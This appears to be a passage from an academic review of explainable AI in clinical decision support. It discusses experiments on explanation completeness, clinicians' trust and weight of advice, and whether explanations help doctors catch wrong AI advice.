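Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, found that simplified explanations can confuse people. They studied soundness (how truthful each part of an explanation is) separately from completeness (how much of the system it describes). Soundness is close to faithfulness, as the term is used in this dispute.

They built a program that recommended songs. It looked for artists in the listening habits of 15 people with similar tastes, then chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. Seventeen participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight songs each and received explanations on paper. There were four versions:

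| Version | How it explained the choice of song | What else it included |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the actual trees | All 15 similar listeners, a confidence figure and a flowchart of the whole process |
| Medium on both | One tree that approximated the 100 | Ten similar listeners and a confidence figure |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the actual trees | Five similar listeners |
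| Complete but unsound | A rule with a single feature, such as loudness | All 15 similar listeners, a confidence figure and a flowchart of the whole process |

Participants with the fullest version got three of the four highest scores for understanding the program, and most of those with the medium version scored near the bottom. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to work best and the fullest one to overwhelm people. Accurate detail without an overview also worked badly. Participants who saw the actual trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more details about twice as often as the others, and those who saw the trees without the flowchart had some of the poorest understanding.

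Participants thought the single-feature version was worth the effort of reading, but the three lowest trust scores came from this group. One of these participants could not understand why the explanation kept going back to loudness and never mentioned energy or anything else. Reducing a complicated model to one top reason therefore risks losing some users' trust.

The study had only four or five people per version, and none of them had to make a decision that mattered. The sessions lasted up to two hours, and Kulesza and colleagues wanted participants to understand the program well enough to correct it, which a dermatologist deciding about one mole does not need to do.

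Much of the information that made the explanations more complete was also system-level. The flowchart, for example, was the same for every song, and half of the participants who correctly described how the program chose artists had referred to it. A hospital could teach doctors this information once, during training, and keep the explanation of each case short.

However, telling people once what information a program uses may not be enough. Every participant had a full list of the program's inputs, yet all of them assumed at some point that it used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. A doctor could easily make the same mistake and assume a program had used the patient's notes.

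Software can also offer more detail to those who want it. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who opened a detailed explanation step by step took in much more than people who got a summary, but reported about the same mental load. People who got all the detail at once did not consistently write better critiques than those who got a summary. These explanations were about training data rather than individual patients, so the results may not apply in a busy clinic.

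### Feeling that one understands

Another objection is that a short explanation may make doctors think they understand more than they do. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out, step by step, how some of them worked. Afterwards, the participants rated their understanding lower. People were less overconfident about facts, such as the names of capital cities, than about how things work.

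A dermatologist who reads "irregular streaks" may recognise the term, feel that she knows why the software flagged the mole, and stop looking. Her satisfaction would be poor evidence that the explanation was good enough. In the training data study, people preferred summaries because they felt comfortable with them, but the researchers caution that a summary can be easy to use without being adequate.

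This is a real risk, but Rozenblit and Keil did not compare short explanations with long ones. Their participants were overconfident before they received any explanation, so it is unclear whether longer explanations would make doctors less overconfident. The experiment does suggest a remedy, which is to have people use their understanding instead of rating it. A trainer could show doctors the summary with two scores of 17.5 and ask what the program would predict if the blood pressure were normal. Anyone who answered 22.5% would then learn what the summary had left out.

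### The appeal of simple models

Grote's argument is mainly about simple models, but it also raises problems for brief explanations. He thinks opacity matters when it hinders something people need to do. The two purposes he names in medicine are making sure that a model works outside its training conditions and helping clinicians and software make good decisions together.

Explanations of single cases do little for the first purpose. Grote cites a study of models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many of the models relied on features such as text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A heat map can expose a fault that glaring, but it cannot show how the whole model works.

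For the second purpose, Grote doubts that heat maps are reliable enough, since some methods produce much the same map for an untrained network. He also points out that medical knowledge is incomplete, so if the software highlights an area that doctors normally ignore, a doctor may not be able to tell whether it has picked up an artefact or found a real sign of disease that people have missed. The explanation could then leave her less certain.

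Grote prefers to build the explanation into the model. He doubts that very simple models, such as decision trees, can match neural networks on the hardest tasks, so he favours networks with some readable parts. His main example is Barnett and colleagues' system for assessing lumps on mammograms. It highlights the part of the image it uses and compares that part with typical lump edges, which it learned partly from radiologists' markings. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote acknowledges that it is unclear how the system compares with an unrestricted network, and that nobody has yet shown it reduces diagnostic errors.

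A system like this can still give a brief explanation, such as "the edge of this lump resembles these two malignant ones". So Grote's argument is compatible with brevity, and his concern about mental load supports it. He challenges post hoc explanations, whatever their length, but he admits that the line between post hoc and built-in explanations is blurry. It isn't obvious that a heat map becomes more faithful because developers build it into the network's last layers instead of adding it on top.

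### Which omissions do harm

An omission is harmless if the missing fact would not have changed what the doctor concluded, checked or did. The network's individual weights can be left out because a doctor at the bedside could not use them, though an auditor may need them.

Whether other omissions matter depends on the case. Grote imagines a LIME explanation of a kidney failure prediction that gives 25% of the weight to the patient's advanced age, 20% to high blood pressure and 15% to high creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. The remaining 40% is left out. If it consists of 40 unrelated lab values with about 1% each, the doctor probably loses nothing by not seeing them. But if the ward the patient is on accounts for all of it, the explanation has left out the most important factor.

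A list of the largest influences would have put the ward first. The ward would be missing only if the designers had chosen reasons by how familiar they were. exAID, with its fixed list of features, has this weakness, and an explanation of the COVID-19 models that named only medical findings would have hidden the fault. Designers should therefore choose reasons by how much they influenced the output, and try to word them intuitively. The doctor needs to see any strange factor that had a large influence, even though it may puzzle her.

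Small influences can matter when they add up. Suppose the predicted risk is 24%, the hospital acts at 20%, and the explanation leaves out six lab values that each add one percentage point. If all six came from the same contaminated blood sample, correcting them could bring the prediction down to 18%. The same omission would be harmless at a predicted risk of 60%.

Leaving out a combination is also harmful if the doctor would then misjudge what a new measurement means, as she did with the blood pressure cuff. So is leaving out strong evidence against the advice. In one exAID example, the features listed after "despite" were the only hint that the lesion labelled a nevus was a melanoma.

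The doctor cannot apply this test herself, because she would have to see the missing facts to know whether they mattered. Developers would have to apply it before release, by comparing short explanations with fuller ones for many patients and checking whether the omitted facts would have changed a decision.

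## Whether explanations increase clinicians' trust and use of advice

A doctor who cannot check what an explanation leaves out has to take it partly on trust, as she does a certificate. Developers often hope that explanations will make doctors trust medical AI more and follow its advice more often. Some researchers have interviewed clinicians about what would make them trust medical AI, while others have run experiments in which they gave clinicians advice with and without explanations and recorded how they used it. The experimental results are less favourable to explanations than the interviews suggest.

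### What clinicians ask for

Doctors wanted explanations long before neural networks reached hospitals. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An analysis of physician attitudes regarding computer-based clinical consultation systems*, asked physicians what they would need from programs that gave advice about patients, and the ability to explain that advice ranked first. Earlier surveys had found physicians supportive of medical computing, but *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a book chapter based on the article, mentions a 1979 study which noted that they might be reluctant to accept it in clinical use. Shortliffe had built MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred rules. It could list the rules behind its advice, so faithful explanations were fairly easy to provide.

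Clinicians in recent interviews still ask for reasons, but they also mention testing and oversight. For *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), Cooper, Haroon and colleagues interviewed 20 British clinicians, most of them GPs, about a planned tool that would suggest treatments for patients with several long-term conditions. Nine said they would have more confidence in a recommendation if the tool explained it, especially if it was unfamiliar. Eleven expected such tools to be strongly grounded in research and rigorously governed, as other medical devices are. One GP said he would trust the tool because he assumed it had been through the right governance, and that double-checking it would defeat its purpose. A trainee GP said she would check for herself, partly because she would not know how up to date the tool was.

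Eleven people brought up oversight in conversation and nine brought up explanation, but this doesn't show that oversight matters more. Eighteen of the 20 had little or no experience of AI in health care, so they were mostly predicting how they would feel about using it.

The 14 kidney transplant physicians in Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022), *Nothing works without the doctor*, had tried an experimental system that predicted whether a patient would reject or lose a transplanted kidney within 90 days. The system had done well in internal tests, but using it had not made the physicians' own predictions more accurate. The physicians wanted it to be more explainable. They also said that any treatment they chose should rest on prospective clinical studies, though this comment was about treatments, not software.

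Some clinicians want an explanation only in certain cases. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a prototype to 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. It displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer controls the virus. One participant would look at the explanation only if the software's estimate of the risk differed from their own. Another wanted to know what contributed to the risk in order to act on it, for example by helping with transport if a patient was missing treatment for lack of it. A third distrusted AI in general and would need more than a certificate or an explanation, but might come to trust the software after using it alongside normal practice and seeing that it helped.

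None of these studies had clinicians choose between regulatory approval, validation and explanation, so none separates their effects on trust. A choice experiment could do this by showing clinicians many pairs of imaginary products, such as one with a certificate but no explanations and another with explanations but no certificate. Researchers could then estimate from the choices how much each feature mattered. The citizens' juries that Hatherley and colleagues cite do not answer this question, because the jurors were not clinicians and a certificate is not the same as a high accuracy figure.

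### Weight of advice

To find out how much clinicians use advice, researchers often ask for an estimate before and after they see it. They then calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that the clinician moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's chance of survival at 40%. The software's estimate is 70%, and she changes hers to 50%. She has moved 10 of the 30 percentage points between her first estimate and the software's, so the weight of advice is 10/30, or about 0.33. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40% and 1 if she had moved to 70%.

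The measure is undefined if the doctor's first estimate already matches the advice, and it exaggerates small changes if the two are close. If the advice is 70%, a doctor who moves from 69% to 70% scores 1, the same as one who moves from 40% to 70%. The measure also doesn't show whether the doctor was right to move, since the best score is 0 when the first estimate was right and the software was wrong.

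Researchers also differ in how they score a doctor who moves away from the advice. Some score this as 0. Others use the size of the change regardless of direction, so a doctor who went from 40% to 30% would get the same 0.33 as the one who went to 50%.

### Two experiments with different results

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, used this measure with 32 anaesthetists and intensive care doctors in Vienna, whose task was to decide who should get an intensive care bed during a shortage. Each doctor had up to four hours to read the records of 59 real, critically ill patients and estimate each one's chance of survival, before and after seeing a computer's estimate. The researchers told the doctors that one of two independent AI systems would help them with each patient. In fact, both systems gave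 the same estimate, calculated in advance, and differed only in that one showed a graphic of the factors that had supposedly influenced it most.

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, recruited 28 health workers online, including 20 nurses and 5 doctors. Each participant saw two patients and estimated each one's chance of soon having a heart attack. For one patient, the software showed only its prediction that the patient would have a heart attack. For the other, it also highlighted the past diagnoses that had led to this prediction, marked missing ones that would have changed it, and summarised both in a few sentences. The researchers used only patients for whom the prediction was correct.

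| | Vienna doctors | Online health workers |
|---|---|---|
| Median weight of advice with explanation | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Median weight of advice without explanation | 0.35 | 0 |
| *p* value for the difference | 0.115 | 0.002 |
| Reported trust | 7 out of 10 with explanation, 4 without | No significant difference |

A *p* value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect. The Vienna difference could easily be due to chance, and it goes against the researchers' expectation that explained advice would have more influence. In the online experiment, explanations clearly made the advice more influential.

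The two groups gave explained advice the same median weight, but advice without an explanation moved the Vienna doctors about a third of the way towards it and typically did not move the online participants at all. The form of the advice is one likely reason. The Vienna doctors got a percentage, which they could average with their own, and when they changed their estimate they typically went about halfway. The online participants got a flat statement that the patient would have a heart attack. The researchers scored this as 100%, so a nurse could follow it completely only by calling a heart attack certain. An explanation may therefore matter more when the advice itself contains little information, but this is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in profession, time pressure and number of patients.

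The explanations also differed in quality. Panigutti and colleagues used a real explanation method, but the Vienna graphic mixed real factors with invented ones, and the researchers generated its values at random. Some of the doctors questioned the factors. The Vienna result is therefore good evidence that merely adding an explanation does not make advice more influential, but weaker evidence about faithful explanations.

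The trust ratings are harder to interpret. The doctors in Vienna gave the ratings of 7 and 4 from memory, about eight to fourteen months after their sessions, and the figures include only those who remembered. At the end of the sessions, their median trust in the software overall was 4. If the later ratings are accurate, the doctors had more trust in the system that showed them partly made-up reasons. In that case, an explanation can increase trust without being faithful, so a hospital should not take its doctors' trust as evidence that the explanations are sound.

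The online participants followed the system more when it came with explanations, but they did not trust it more. Over half had asked for an explanation when they did not get one, but most were dissatisfied with the one they got. One doctor said the explanation made the decision "more of a lengthy and arduous process".

### Prescriptions and diagnoses

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. For each patient, the doctor saw either no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggestion, or an AI's suggestion with a simple display of the features that most influenced it. The AI's suggestions changed the doses doctors chose, but suggestions with explanations had no more influence than those without.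 The study also found no link between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how much the explanations affected what they prescribed.

This agrees with the Vienna result. Intensive care doctors seem willing to give some weight to a computer's number without an explanation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation that included deliberately unsafe suggestions, physicians changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion.

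*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found better results for explanations. In its experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of skin lesions on their own, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and the reasons for it. The software gave its reasons by naming the features of melanoma it had found and outlining them on the image. The AI's diagnosis alone raised the clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on nevi) from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the reasons raised it to 73.2%, but this further increase could be due to chance.

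The reasons did increase clinicians' trust, by a reported 17.52%, and their confidence in their own diagnoses, by 12.25%. Both increases were statistically significant, but they look smaller in the average scores. Average trust rose by about 3.5%, from about 6.7 when clinicians saw only the diagnosis to about 6.95 when they also saw the reasons. The larger figure is presumably an average of the percentage changes for individual images, and such averages tend to exaggerate increases. If one score rises from 2 to 4 (100%) and another falls from 4 to 2 (50%), the average change is a 25% increase, although the average score is unchanged.

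The clinicians also agreed with the software slightly more often when they saw its reasons, in 79.5% of cases compared with 77.1%. On images that the software got wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%. That second increase was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that trust increased only for correct advice.

Also, every clinician saw the unexplained diagnoses before the explained ones, so by the last phase they had more practice with the software and had already judged the same images. Either could have made them more confident. A fairer design would have given half of them the explanations first.

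However, practice does not always increase trust. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, also used a fixed order, showing 28 clinicians an AI's diagnoses of breast images with increasing supporting detail. Trust did not rise significantly at any step, and clinicians agreed less with the most detailed version than with the diagnosis alone.

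### The 2024 review

For *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) looked for every study that had measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust, and found ten. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the kind of explanation. The reviewers conclude that explanations can increase trust, particularly if they are clear, concise and relevant to clinical practice, but that complex or contradictory ones can reduce it.

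The five positive studies are weaker evidence than they first appear. One, a survey of 295 doctors in Taiwan, found that those who considered AI results more explainable were also more inclined to trust and use them. Because the survey only compared opinions, it cannot show that an explanation changed anyone's mind. In another study, 70% of pathology specialists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. A third did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured their trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies.

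A much larger experiment by Gaube and colleagues was among the studies that found no effect. In it, 223 physicians read X-rays with and without marks showing the reason for the advice. The marks made little difference to trust, but they helped the physicians who were not radiologists diagnose more accurately. An explanation may therefore be useful even if it doesn't increase reported trust in the software.

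The reviewers ran their search in March 2023, before the Vienna, prescribing and melanoma studies came out, and their ten studies do not include the online heart attack experiment. The three later studies slightly strengthen the evidence that explanations affect trust, but add less to the evidence that clinicians use explained advice more. Of the experiments described here, only the small online one found a large effect on behaviour.

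### Why trust and behaviour come apart

Trust ratings may partly reflect whether clinicians agreed with the advice. In the melanoma study, clinicians gave an average trust score of 7.55 when they agreed with the software's diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not. Rezaeian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between trust and agreement, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A doctor whose opinion matches the software's advice may rate it highly, but she has no reason to change her decision. A hospital can therefore learn little from her rating about what she will do when the advice contradicts her opinion.

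Explanations can also lead doctors to follow advice more in some cases and less in others. Suppose a doctor sees that a survival estimate depends heavily on the patient's age. If she had overlooked his age, she may move her own estimate closer to the software's. If she knows that he is unusually fit for his age, she may move it less than she would have without the explanation. Both reactions are sensible, and in both cases she may think better of the software for showing its reasons. But the two reactions could cancel out in the average weight of advice across many patients.

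Many explanations probably go unread. Some clinicians in the review's interviews skipped them because they were slow, complex or redundant, and others looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. An unread explanation cannot change a decision, but it may still reassure the doctor, as a certificate does, because it suggests that somebody could check the software's reasons.

Trust and behaviour are related, though. In Vienna, doctors who said they trusted the software more also gave its advice more weight (correlation 0.56). This correlation compares different doctors, some of whom are more willing than others to rely on a computer. It doesn't show that raising a sceptical doctor's trust score with an explanation would make her use the software more.

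Following advice more often would not always improve decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave critical care physicians imperfect recommendations for difficult cases. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, but would have done so in only 31.8% if they had always followed the advice.

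### Explanations for a system known to be certified

None of these experiments varied what clinicians knew about certification. The Vienna doctors heard that their systems used "the latest machine learning technology", which is no evidence of safety. Doctors in a hospital normally know or assume that someone has approved the software they use, as the British GP did, so an explanation may increase their trust less than it would for volunteers trying an unknown prototype.

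An experiment could test this by telling a random half of the clinicians that the software is certified and for what use. Both halves would then see the same advice about the same patients, with an explanation in some cases and not in others. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Average weight of advice | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Not told about certification | 0.25 | 0.40 |
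| Told that the system is certified | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Here an explanation adds 0.15 for clinicians who know nothing about certification but only 0.02 for those who know that the system is certified. Either an explanation or knowledge of the certification makes the advice more influential, but having both adds little. If the bottom right figure were 0.55, an explanation would add as much for clinicians who know about the certification as for those who don't. The researchers would also have to collect trust ratings during the session, since results for trust and use of advice can differ.

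A hospital that has already bought a certified system needs only the two groups in the bottom row. It could tell all its doctors about the certificate and compare their decisions with and without explanations. Researchers who want to compare certification with explanation as sources of trust need all four groups.

Researchers could usefully add a group that sees the validation results. Doctors may assume that a certificate reflects stronger evidence than it does, since certification often rests only on retrospective studies. A doctor who learned this might trust the certificate less and want an explanation more. Researchers should also use software that is actually certified, so that they don't have to deceive participants, and show the explanations it really produces.

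Such a study would have to be large. Laxar and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of 0.2 in the weight of advice. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about four times as much data, and detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about a hundred times as much.

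## Whether explanations help clinicians notice wrong advice

Even certified systems give wrong advice. The mole classifier, for example, raised 190 false alarms and missed 5 melanomas. If explanations helped doctors catch such errors, even someone who cares only about outcomes would have a reason to want them. Trust ratings and the weight doctors give to advice don't show whether doctors reject wrong advice. Researchers have tested whether explanations help by mixing wrong advice in with right advice, and the results so far are mostly discouraging.

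### What an explanation would have to do

For this to work, explanations of wrong advice have to look different from explanations of right advice, and the doctor has to be able to see the difference before she knows the answer. Suppose the mole classifier names one feature, such as streaks, with each of its 235 flags. The doctor looks for the feature and dismisses the flag if she cannot find it. Here are two ways this might turn out (the numbers are invented):

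| | Melanomas without the named feature | Harmless lesions without it | Flags left | Share of those that are melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations differ | 3 of 45 | 95 of 190 | 137 | 31% |
| Explanations do not differ | 9 of 45 | 38 of 190 | 188 | 19% |

In the first row, she dismisses half the false alarms but misses three melanomas. In the second, she dismisses one flag in five from each group. She misses nine melanomas and the remaining flags are no more reliable than before, though each dismissal would have seemed justified to her.

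Reasons for the flags would not help her catch the 5 melanomas that the classifier did not flag. She would need reasons for the "harmless" results too.

If the software is usually right, an explanation that makes doctors follow all advice more often will raise their average accuracy, even though they will also follow wrong advice more often. Experiments therefore need to report results for right and wrong advice separately. Some experiments do not allow this comparison. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a favourable result, but its participants saw only correct advice.

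### A model built to mislead

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI model rated how likely each disease was. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also saw explanations and 231 did not. Each explanation was a heat map over the chest X-ray.

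Some of the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell from that baseline.

| | Rating only | Rating with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about −9 |

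When the models were biased, showing heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, about a fifth, and even that gain could be due to chance.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. The explanations therefore differed visibly when the model was at fault, and a clinician could in principle have checked them. But she would have had to notice that the highlighting was over bone, guess that the model was using bone density as a proxy for age, and conclude that the rating was worthless. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

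An auditor comparing the heat maps of several hundred elderly patients would probably have seen the pattern. The experiment is evidence against relying on doctors to find this kind of fault while treating individual patients.

### Boxes and look-alike X-rays

Between April and September 2022, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious AI tool called ChestAId. For each physician, the researchers randomly assigned correct advice to six cases and wrong advice to the other two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease and a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's.

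| | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with look-alike X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians got about three in four diagnoses wrong with either kind of explanation, and the small difference between the two kinds could easily be due to chance. Physicians also spent less time on advice that came with a box, roughly 19 or 20 seconds compared with 23, and accepted it faster whether or not it was right. The researchers describe this as reliance without verification.

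Everyone in the experiment got an explanation with the advice, so the experiment shows only that one kind of explanation worked better than the other when the advice was correct. Three radiologists made the explanations by hand, including those for wrong advice. A box that an expert draws to look realistic will not contain the oddities that a faulty model might produce, such as a highlight on a bone, so the physicians had fewer signs of wrong advice than real software might have given them.

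### Ten clinicians and 65 scans

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in Oxford in which nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so none of them had been trained to do this by eye. Each estimated the age in 65 images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched regions of the scan to similar regions of scans in the model's training data.

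The ten participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when explanations were added. The second fall was not statistically significant. Six participants did better with explanations than with the estimate alone, two of them by 7.1 days, while four did worse, two of them by more than 4 days. None of the information the researchers had about the participants beforehand, such as their age or experience, predicted who would benefit from explanations.

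The clinicians' comments give some idea of why. One who improved said that seeing which parts of the scan the model used had increased their trust and understanding. Another found the heat maps and boxes "very confusing" because they often bore no relation to the scan and hardly changed. One of those who did much worse had lost interest in the algorithm's estimates and stopped revealing them. A fourth said they needed no explanation beyond proof of accuracy, which is essentially London's view.

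The study provides less evidence about catching errors than about following good advice. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so a participant who copied all its estimates would have beaten the group's best average. But some of those estimates must have been far off, because their errors varied widely. If explanations had helped participants notice the bad estimates, they should have got better at moving towards the model only when it was closer to the truth than they were. The share of cases in which they did this rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which could also be chance.

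### Explanations written by language models

Unlike a heat map, a fluent written explanation can state what the software saw as well as where. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations on the public and doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) summarised it as a warning about persuasive explanations.

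The 623 members of the public each classified 12 photographs as melanoma or nevus. A classifier gave its answer and confidence for each photograph, and was right on 10 of the 12. Some people saw only this, while others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can interpret images. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

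| Explanation | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written by GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more an explanation helped when the classifier was right, the more it hurt when the classifier was wrong. Compared with no explanation, the written one raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Because the classifier was usually right, the average gain was still larger with the written explanation (7.7 points) than without one (4.8 points). Judging by average accuracy alone would therefore favor the written explanation, even though it was the worst at helping people notice errors. By these figures, written explanations would lower average accuracy only if the classifier were wrong more than about 42% of the time.

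GPT-4V seldom made up features. It justified whatever the classifier had predicted, and an unusual mole usually has some feature that can be cited in support. For one harmless mole that the classifier had called a melanoma, it wrote that the two halves did not match. Such asymmetry is a standard warning sign, and a layperson is unlikely to know when to discount it.

The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph, with up to three guesses. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever the explanation. But working alone, they put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. A physician who would have been wrong anyway could adopt the software's mistake without changing her score. The data therefore don't quite show that clinicians caught the AI's errors, which is how Zewe reports the result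 in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

The physicians also seem to have been reluctant to follow the software's advice in general. The software was right about 79% of the time, yet with its help the physicians' first choice was right in only about a third of cases. Some may have put its suggestion second or third, since the right disease was among their three guesses about 60% of the time. But if they resisted much of the right advice too, their resistance to wrong advice is weaker evidence that they noticed it was wrong.

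Xu and colleagues also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task, and classed as "deferential" anyone who was never right when the software was wrong. More of the students fell into this class, which fits the idea that expertise protects against deference. But this measure also fails to separate deference from difficulty. Each participant saw about 2.5 cases with wrong advice, so a physician who ignored the software and was right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a 74% chance (0.885 to the power 2.5) of getting them all wrong and being classed as deferential. Expertise made less difference in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where qualified radiographers were not significantly more accurate than students.

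Zewe also says that the clinicians did best with a bare prediction. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with GPT-4V's explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, physicians who got the written explanations had a better sense of when they were right, even when the software was wrong. A doctor who is unsure may ask for a second opinion, though the experiment did not give anyone that option.

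### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

A trial with radiologists seems to show the opposite. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave four groups, totalling 101 American radiologists, 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. Of the three groups that GPT-4 advised, one got an answer with little or no reasoning, one got a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and one got an answer with step-by-step reasoning. The group given step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 points above the group without AI and 7.2 above the group given little more than an answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors.

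Their own figures for wrong advice support this only in part:

| What GPT-4 provided | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with little or no reasoning | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Answer with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges arise because the researchers separated cases where the accompanying explanation was itself correct from cases where it was not.)

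Radiologists did far better with step-by-step reasoning than with the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options seems complete, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw hardly any reasoning. Their advantage seems to have come from following right advice more often and from getting more of it, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was correct, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

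The 30% figure also comes from only four patients. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was wrong on four of the 20 cases, and 23 radiologists saw those four, so the figure represents 28 of 92 judgements. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer errors, leaving even fewer wrong answers to study.

### Answers that can be checked

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes a reason why results like these are so common. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

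Fok and Weld use the example of a maze. A program outputs that there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she can only trust the program or solve the maze herself. If the program draws the path, she can trace it in seconds and reject it if it crosses a wall, without knowing how the program found it. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions can take very long to find but are quick to check.

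Checking of this kind can make even poor software useful. For example, suppose software that sorts images into 1,000 categories is right only 10% of the time, and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If she can always tell when the software is right, she can accept those answers and classify the rest herself. Her accuracy then rises from 80% to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

Most explanations in medicine do not offer this, because they describe how the software reached its answer. Fok and Weld point out two ways that misleads people. The software can give a credible reason for a wrong answer, like GPT-4V's remark about the mole's two halves. When it gives a bad reason for a correct answer, a careful user may reject the answer, and at best has to start again.

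Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments, most of them outside medicine. They judged that the explanation did not let people verify the answer in 24 of these, and in those 24 it never clearly helped people and software do better together than either did alone. The other five involved mazes, trivia and other questions where people could verify the answer, and there people and software did do better together. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results were known, and only one of the 29 was about treating patients. The theory needs a test in which researchers decide beforehand which explanations are checkable.

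Medical tasks differ a good deal in this respect:

- A fracture is close to the maze. If the software marks a spot on a rib, the radiologist can look for the break there. In the ChestAId experiment, physicians with correct advice found a rib fracture in 45 of 70 readings with a box and in 42 of 91 with a look-alike X-ray.
- A "normal" result offers nothing to mark, so the only way to check it is to read the whole image again. Fok and Weld note the same one-sidedness in mazes, because a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists.
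- A mole falls in between. A dermatologist can see whether the streaks are there, but harmless moles sometimes have them too.
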